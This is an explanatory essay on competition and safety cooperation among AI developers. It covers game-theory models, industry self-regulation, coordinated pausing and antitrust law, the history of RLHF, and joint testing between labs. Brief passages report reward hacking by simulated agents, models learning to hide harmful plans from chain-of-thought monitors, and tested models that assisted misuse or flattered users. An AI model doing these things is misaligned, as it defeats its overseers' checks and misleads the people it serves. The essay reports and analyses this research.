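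The third strategy is to open more of AI development to outsiders. Companies can explain how they decide whether to release a model, allow visitors into their labs or pay people who find faults. Askell and colleagues do not favour complete openness, which could expose private data or help criminals. They suggest that rivals open up gradually, with each step depending on the previous one, so that neither risks much at any stage or gains much by backing out.

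This recommendation concerns information about how careful a rival is. In the 2013 race model, information about capabilities can make teams less careful, so the two need not conflict. A company could let an auditor confirm that it had completed its safety tests without revealing how well its next model performs. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a detailed safety test often reveals what a model can do.

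Finally, Askell and colleagues recommend stronger incentives for companies to be careful. Researchers and the public can praise careful companies and criticise careless ones, customers and philanthropists can direct money to careful companies, and governments can punish dangerous conduct. Chip suppliers could give careful developers early access to their newest chips. Such incentives, if strong, could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperating is in each company's interest.

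Askell and colleagues call all four strategies "robustly desirable" because each should help with at least one of the five factors and is unlikely to harm the others much. They don't test this claim. Joint research could backfire, as Stafford and colleagues later described, by making a dangerous technology just safe enough to tempt companies that would otherwise have waited. The early writers also had not measured how much trust was missing, or whether a visit to a rival's lab would raise trust by 1% or 30%.

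### Promises, shared profits and proof

A promise to cooperate may add very little trust. In the stag hunt above, a company that plans to defect still gets 3 if its rival cooperates but only 2 if its rival defects, so it has a reason to promise cooperation whatever it intends to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990. Promises are more convincing when breaking them would hurt the company or when others can check whether it is keeping them.

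In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A careful leader that believed this would have less reason to fear that OpenAI might overtake it by cutting corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader was careful enough and close enough to success. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and two rivals could easily disagree about whether that condition had been met.

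Companies could also agree in advance to share very large profits from AI, as the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in their "windfall clause". Suppose a company that defects alone in the stag hunt above must give 1 of its 3 to its careful rival. The transfer lowers c to 2 and raises b to 1, so the trust threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The clause would work only if a court could make the winner pay.

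In April 2020, Brundage and dozens of co-authors published a report on how developers could make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements about their conduct that outsiders can check. Their recommendations included outside audits, rewards for finding faults and a shared record of AI incidents.

### Why nuclear operators did better than chemical companies

Competitors in other industries have tried to enforce safety standards on one another. Askell and colleagues cite two American programmes with very different results: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

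Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect each plant, grades its performance and spreads good practice. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, so a poor grade loses a company the respect of its peers. It also raises the company's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets them.

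The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years they faced no independent inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members were not improving their environmental performance faster than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that joining seemed to make pollution worse. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

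Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO worked better because it had an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could monitor the programme and impose serious penalties. Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support this explanation. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the management again, and this time the utility's top executives left.

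The two industries also faced different payoffs. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, so every operator had a strong interest in the others' safety. Most operators were regional monopolies when INPO began, so one could not take another's customers by cutting corners on safety. Chemical companies were more numerous and more varied, and many competed directly.

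The lack of competition does not explain everything. About half of America's reactors later passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse after the reactors changed hands, and improved on some measures. The new owners still answered to INPO and the commission, so her finding fits the view that strong outside enforcement can protect safety when companies compete.

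Like nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, so they should be easier to monitor. A disaster at one would probably damage the others' reputations too. But they compete for the same customers, and in 2019 no American agency had the power to shut one down for unsafe development. An AI version of INPO without such an agency behind it might be more like Responsible Care.

### When a rival's defection is hard to recognise

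Retaliation works only if a company finds out that its rival has defected. In the ten-round example, secretly defecting beats cooperating only if the company can avoid retaliation for at least eleven rounds. If the race lasts two rounds on average, avoiding it for two rounds is enough. Rivals in a fast race therefore need to detect defection much sooner. This is difficult for safety work because competitors can see when a company releases a model, but not which tests it skipped.

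Companies may also disagree about what counts as defection. Askell and colleagues admit that their model divides conduct too neatly into cooperation and defection, since companies can invest any amount in safety. A company may also underinvest by mistake because it does not foresee the consequences. If two companies have only agreed to test their models "thoroughly", one may believe it has kept the agreement while the other feels betrayed.

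The chance of such a misunderstanding grows with the number of rounds. If two careful companies each mistake the other's conduct for defection in one round out of twenty, the chance of at least one mistake over ten rounds is about 64%. If neither company ever forgives, a single mistake ends their cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, though a company that forgives too readily is easy to exploit.

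### Coordinated pausing

A clearer rule would reduce these misunderstandings. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed one for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, pause work on similar models and hold back related research. It would then notify the other developers, who would also pause work on similar models. They would all resume only after investigating the problem, adding safeguards and meeting a safety threshold.

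Without the scheme, if a company discovers a danger and stops, its rivals may carry on, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly or to keep quiet about what it finds. If everyone has to stop, a company that reports a danger loses less of its position in the race.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could coordinate pauses. In the simplest, developers make no binding promise and pause only under public pressure. That pressure may be too weak when billions of dollars are at stake. In the second, they sign a contract with each other and pay a penalty if they break it, but a developer might decide that the lead it would gain is worth the penalty. In the third, a single outside organisation, called a *mutual auditor*, tests every participating developer's models and tells all the developers when to pause and resume. In the fourth, a law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator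 enforces it.

They thought the mutual auditor best balanced the good of society with what companies might accept. It would apply the same tests to everyone and could check, at least partly, whether developers had stopped. But companies might not want to give one organisation so much power over their business. If they hired different auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

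The scheme still needs a definition of failure. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and which other models are similar enough to be included. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is encouraging, but experts who agree on the principle could still disagree about almost every actual model. *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a blog post sympathetic to the idea, adds that companies afraid of falling behind will want a clear justification for pausing.

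### Competition law

American law may forbid some of the most effective agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn certain kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and selling products.

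The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses by its own decision has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A contract between developers is the riskiest arrangement, and separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend. Felstead's central point is that notification, verification and penalties for defection make a pause both credible and legally vulnerable. They give rivals a reason to trust each other, but they also help a court establish that the rivals made an agreement.

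A safety motive may not be a defence in an antitrust case. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk would have no part in any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

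Companies also had less official guidance in 2026 than in 2019, when Askell and colleagues advised them to follow the government's guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Federal agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not cover technologies such as AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

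On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly approved. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their case relied heavily on public statements of support, which are also among the simplest ways for rivals to reassure each other.

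Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried earlier in the year to include a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies.

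Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one recalled that industries had often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Many preferred official guidance, including quick answers from the agencies when companies ask whether a particular plan is legal. Such answers could help with joint testing or shared standards, but they would do less for a binding pause, because an agency's approval does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

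Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other, even if they all stopped at once. Each company would also need less trust in the others, if it trusted the government to detect and punish any that carried on.

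## Sharing safety research with competitors

Publishing a safety method makes it easier for every developer to take precautions. A developer can publish without a promise from its rivals, and nobody has to stop selling anything, so competition law is much less of an obstacle than it is to a coordinated pause. OpenAI and DeepMind tried joint safety research in 2017, two years before Askell and colleagues recommended it.

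The stag hunt with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2 has a trust threshold of 2/3. If a free method lowers the cost of careful development by 1, a rises to 5 and b to 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. A careful company then loses less if its rival rushes ahead, and a careless company can no longer claim that precautions are too expensive or that nobody knows how to take them.

The threshold falls only if the method helps careful companies more than careless ones. If it also improves a careless company's product by 1, c rises to 4 and d to 3, and the threshold returns to 2/3. All the companies are richer, but none has more reason to be careful. Risk compensation could make matters worse if companies respond to safer technology by releasing systems they would otherwise have held back.

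### Bostrom's case for selective openness

OpenAI's founders named the company for openness, and Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna thought people were right to fear a concentration of power over advanced AI, but noted that safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) reaches different conclusions about openness for different kinds of information.

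Bostrom worried most about openness about algorithms and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working AI but needs six more months to finish the mechanism that controls it. If a rival is just behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A leader in a close race would also fall behind if it used controls that made its AI run a hundred times slower. The more competitors near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

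He thought that openness about science might do little harm in the early years, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. A developer could stop publishing when the danger became serious. But if it keeps that option, its present openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI later.

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. A developer can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, because capability tests give it more objective feedback. Outside researchers can correct some of its optimism about safety. They may also put a larger share of their effort into safety than the developer does, since the developer has stronger selfish reasons to work on performance. If a developer is unusually altruistic, outsiders might dilute its concern for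 safety, but Bostrom warned that most groups will think this of themselves.

He was less sure about openness on capabilities. It would help outsiders forecast risks and invest in solutions, and would let governments see when to intervene. But he also cited his own 2013 race model, in which knowledge of capabilities can make teams less careful.

Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals, plans and governance. It helps projects whose aims appeal to many people, and it can reassure competitors. A company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it, which the 2013 model represents as lower enmity. Bostrom suggested that developers could own shares in one another, pledge to collaborate and let a trusted third party monitor their progress.

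The condition he attached to sharing safety techniques is the weak point. A technique that makes a system do what people want also tends to make it more useful, so a developer cannot always share the safety benefit without sharing a commercial one.

### A common list of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five research problems that people could begin to work on with existing technology. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

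"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to reach a mess (*negative side effects*), or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none (*reward hacking*). It might throw away someone's phone because its designers do not have time to check every decision (*scalable oversight*). While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket (*safe exploration*). Habits that worked in an office might be dangerous in a factory (*distributional shift*).

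Reward hacking had already happened in simple systems. In a 2017 interview with Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei described an AI player that was supposed to win a boat race. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the player circled a small lagoon full of targets and never finished.

The paper's purpose was partly to change how researchers talked about safety. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. Amodei told Wiblin that many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about malevolent machines attacking their creators. He wanted problems that had a present-day version researchers could test and a more dangerous future version.

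Employees of rival laboratories could write such a list together because their employers gave up almost nothing by allowing it. The companies did not have to share a product or commit to solving any of the problems before a release. The list influenced practice through the experiments that followed, the best known of which was also a joint project.

### The 2017 experiment

Amodei and Christiano had both moved to OpenAI by 2017. They and their colleague Tom Brown worked with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind on a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he had considered starting with simulated feedback, but that Amodei, then his manager, convinced him to use real people immediately.

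In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and a programmer normally writes the rule that gives the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced that rule with people's judgments. A person watched two one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second neural network, the *reward predictor*, learned to predict these choices. The system then trained to maximise the predicted reward, and people compared clips of its new behaviour.

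If the predictor gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

A clip whose total is 1 higher should win 73% of the time, and one whose total is 2 higher, 88%. The researchers adjusted the predictor so its probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

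They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, without showing the system the true reward or the game's score. With about 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the system did better than a standard one trained on the score. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

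The method was most useful for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand and got a less elegant backflip.

Training with human feedback was also cheap. For an Atari game, five hours of human judgments would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. However, each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

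When people gave feedback only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. A robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth. But the broader problem has lasted, because the method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, who cannot always see what has gone wrong.

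Both companies presented the work as the start of a longer partnership. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that safety research had to be open and collaborative so that developers would adopt the best practices as widely as possible. Wiblin wrote in his summary of the Amodei interview that the two companies were cooperating closely so that there would be "no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe".

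Researchers from the two companies published a second joint paper in 2018, on combining human comparisons with demonstrations. The collaboration produced a working method, evidence that the method was affordable, and personal ties between the safety teams, but no rule about when either company could release a product.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), took five years to reach a mass-market product. Christiano tried it on language models in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, Leike, who had moved from DeepMind,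 replaced him.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT, and raters preferred its smallest version to the full-size GPT-3. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers that the model had produced. A reward predictor learned from these rankings, much as an earlier predictor had learned from clips of robots. Finally, the researchers trained the model to give answers that the predictor scored highly.

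In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of good answers in its instructions, the figure fell to 71%. Since 50% would be a tie, these examples alone removed about two fifths of InstructGPT's advantage.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and the chatbot reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had shared a safety method, but OpenAI and Google still raced to release products that used it.

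### Did the method speed up the race?

The researchers foresaw that safety work might have commercial uses. In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that his work might speed up AI progress "a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor. He said in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems. Such research is easier to fund, but a company can also adopt the results without caring about safety.

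Christiano defended the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder problems, such as how to supervise a system that can deceive its supervisors, until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He also thought that others would have developed the method once it became commercially important. He added that holding it back might have hidden how capable language models already were, which would have slowed progress at first but led to a more abrupt jump later.

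Critics replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that training with human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

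Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He believed a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this, because human feedback gives developers finer control over what a model refuses to say. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly towards users in February 2023, as an example of what happens without human feedback. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and others thought Microsoft might simply have used poor training data.

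The InstructGPT results fit a position between the two. Human feedback made answers much better, but a few good examples in the instructions produced part of that gain. The figures do not show how many people would have used ChatGPT if it had learned only by imitation.

The two disagreed less about the size of the effect. Habryka put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These are informal guesses, and a few weeks may matter less than Habryka's other concern, that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race.

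Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because someone else would have developed it anyway, or done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and in a different way matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The reply is sound, but any head start that gave safety researchers more time to study the method's faults also gave companies more time to make money from it.

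Most of this exchange was about whether OpenAI should have done the research, not whether it should have shared it. Publication seems to have spread the method slowly. The 2017 paper was free to read for five years before ChatGPT's release, yet the main companies using the method to train chatbots in that time were OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. All three employed people who had helped develop it. Amodei and Brown were among Anthropic's founders, and Irving and Legg were at DeepMind. Other developers adopted it widely only after ChatGPT's success. Meta, for example, used it for Llama 2 in July 2023.

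Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of shared safety research changing what rivals did. Models trained with it refuse dangerous requests more often, which reduced some harms. But companies had a commercial reason to use RLHF, so its spread is weak evidence that they would adopt a safety method that cost them money and had no commercial benefit.

### What companies share now

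Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety standards and research. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could be dangerous.

Warnings of this kind are easier to share than most safety research. If a criminal finds a way around one company's safeguards, the same method may work on another company's model. A company that warns its competitors gives away little of commercial value and can expect useful warnings in return. But the Forum does not publish the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how often one company has changed a safeguard because of another's report. The companies also fund and govern the Forum, so it is not the independent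 monitor that Bostrom had in mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the early summer of 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies looked at *propensities*, meaning how a model tends to behave in a simulated situation, and did not try to estimate the full risk of real-world harm. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* adds that each company gave the other temporary access with some safety filters relaxed.

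The companies published their findings together in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and in some cases gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users, and sometimes agreed with their delusions. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes.

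A model's ranking depended on the test. o4-mini was among the models more willing to help with misuse, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* lists it among those that resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers described the science behind such tests as "new and far from mature".

A rival has a reason to look for faults that a developer might prefer to miss. Each company also took a risk by letting a competitor publish what it found, which could build trust in a way that a promise does not. But the exercise could not delay or prevent a release, because customers were already using all the models, and OpenAI had replaced several of them in ChatGPT with GPT-5 before the results came out. It is also hard to tell whether the exercise changed later models, because both companies were already working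 on flattery and misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated on safety tests, but in the summer of 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in a commercial dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. It said it would still allow access for safety tests. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates tests similar to those it had run on OpenAI's models. A tool like this may have a more lasting effect than a single set of results, because competitors can use it to test new models before release without Anthropic's help.

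In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another AI system can check it for signs that a model plans to cheat or cause harm. The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this ability. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to hide the plan instead of giving it up. Future models may also reason in a form that people cannot read.

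The joint paper recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI published such measurements in December 2025, so the proposal led to at least some further work. Measuring readability takes fairly little effort, but preserving it may slow development. If a company finds that its models learn faster when they reason without words, it will have to choose between speed and a safeguard that its customers rarely notice. The paper gives it no assurance that its competitors would make the same sacrifice.

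## Public demonstrations of new capabilities

When a developer demonstrates a new model, its rivals learn that the capability is achievable, even if the method stays secret, and they may decide to spend money on it. If the developer also publishes its method, they can skip some of the work. A striking demonstration can attract investors and governments, who may then fund competitors too, or it can frighten a competitor's managers into hurrying. Withholding the technical paper keeps the method from rivals, but it doesn't prevent a demonstration from attracting funding or alarming competitors.

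In the 2013 race model, teams may take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. Three episodes before ChatGPT show how rivals reacted to real demonstrations. In each, it is hard to tell when the rivals would have acted without the demonstration, because a company that launches a similar product six months after a competitor may have been working on it for two years.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

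In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, 3–0. On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

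Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, called AlphaGo's match against Lee a turning point. Two professors who had advised on China's AI plan described AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest spike of 2016 just after the match. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making.

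The two professors' testimony is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. They spoke to the New York Times anonymously, and Ding and Quartz both relied on its report. It is also unclear which match the professors meant. Ding links the remark to Lee's defeat, but the passage reprinted in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* links it to Ke's. The State Council finished its plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke's last game, which is very little time to write a national strategy. If AlphaGo was a reason for having a plan at all, the 2016 match against Lee must have been the main influence.

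Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, also used the Sputnik comparison in a piece for the Asia Society. He was describing the mood in the city's technology district, so his account is better evidence about entrepreneurs than about officials. Some companies did respond. Tencent, for example, built its own Go program, Fine Art, which won a computer tournament in March 2017. DeepMind had described AlphaGo's method in the journal *Nature* in January 2016, so Tencent could draw on a method already shown to work.

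China had begun planning for AI before either match, and AI was one of the 11 areas in the government's "Internet Plus" programme of July 2015. Another foreign prompt came in late 2016, when the Obama administration published three reports on AI and Chinese searches for the term jumped again. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), the defence analyst Elsa Kania says the reports got more attention in China than in America. Chinese readers took them as a sign that the United States was about to launch a major national strategy, which had not quite happened by 2019.

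The timing fits the American reports at least as well as it fits the Go match. In July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat, China announced 15 large science and technology projects for 2030, and AI was not among them. The government added it in February 2017, after the reports came out. This is only suggestive, because a bureaucracy can take a year to act.

The State Council justified the plan by writing that AI had "become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries were adopting strategies for it (English version in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It also hoped that AI would help with an ageing population and slower growth. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) attributed the plan to domestic needs, competition with other countries and the science ministry's wish to stay relevant, and did not mention AlphaGo.

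China would therefore probably have adopted a national AI plan within a year or two even without AlphaGo. AlphaGo may have brought the plan forward by some months and made it more ambitious, but nobody has produced a good estimate of either effect.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. It published the paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the model on its own servers, and later let selected users send it text over the internet. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (December 2022), by Ben Cottier, traces what other developers did next. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text and its training took at least 10²³ calculations.

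DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the first company to make a comparable model public, in May 2021. Meta completed the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just close enough for Cottier to count it as equally good.

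| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and GPT-3's final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. Even so, Meta clearly paid much less by coming later, mainly because chips had improved. Askell and colleagues had conceded that latecomers often make such savings, which reduce the pressure to be first.

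The cost of computing slowed other developers the most, followed by a shortage of people experienced in training very large models. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with universities or state bodies, had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips and ended up with a model about a ninth of the size.

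Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up other developers, more than free computing from sponsors or free software for training large models. He thought the published details of how GPT-3 was trained mattered less, estimating that a full list of a model's training settings saves a developer copying it about 8% of the computing cost. Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers, but had lacked the conviction that such a model would be very useful and that making models bigger would improve them so predictably.

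OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 announcement quiet, and published the paper without its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted examples of it writing working software. These examples drew the public's attention, but researchers at Google and DeepMind did not need social media to learn about the paper. Cottier could not tell whether they responded to the paper, the public excitement or what they had heard privately.

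Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the work of Google and DeepMind on large language models by six months, with a 90% chance that it was between one and 18 months. He first estimated how early GPT-3 had arrived. Based on the average trend in computing for AI, a model that large would have been expected in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. The biggest projects usually run ahead of the average, and allowing for this moved the expected date to July 2020, only two months after the paper. A remark by a researcher at another lab suggested a year. Cottier weighted these three estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gave an average of about 11 months. He then lowered the figure to six, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 had been impressive but not surprising.

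Cottier's figure is a rough estimate, the average of two months and 25 months, and he acknowledged that it was uncertain. The most direct evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher. He told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had begun scaling up their language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

The top companies did not become obviously careless as they sped up, and GPT-3 may have accelerated research without accelerating releases. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

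### The image generators of 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into convincing pictures. The company gave access to a small group of users and added filters against violent and sexual images. Four and a half months later, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a free program of similar quality.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI shows the first DALL-E and releases CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions |
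| December 2021 | Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway publish the method behind Stable Diffusion |
| March 2022 | LAION, a volunteer group, releases a list of 5.85 billion captioned images |
| 6 April 2022 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 |
| 23 May 2022 | Google describes its own generator, Imagen, but does not release it |
| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney opens its generator to the public |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI and its partners release Stable Diffusion |
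| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI drops the waiting list for DALL-E 2 |

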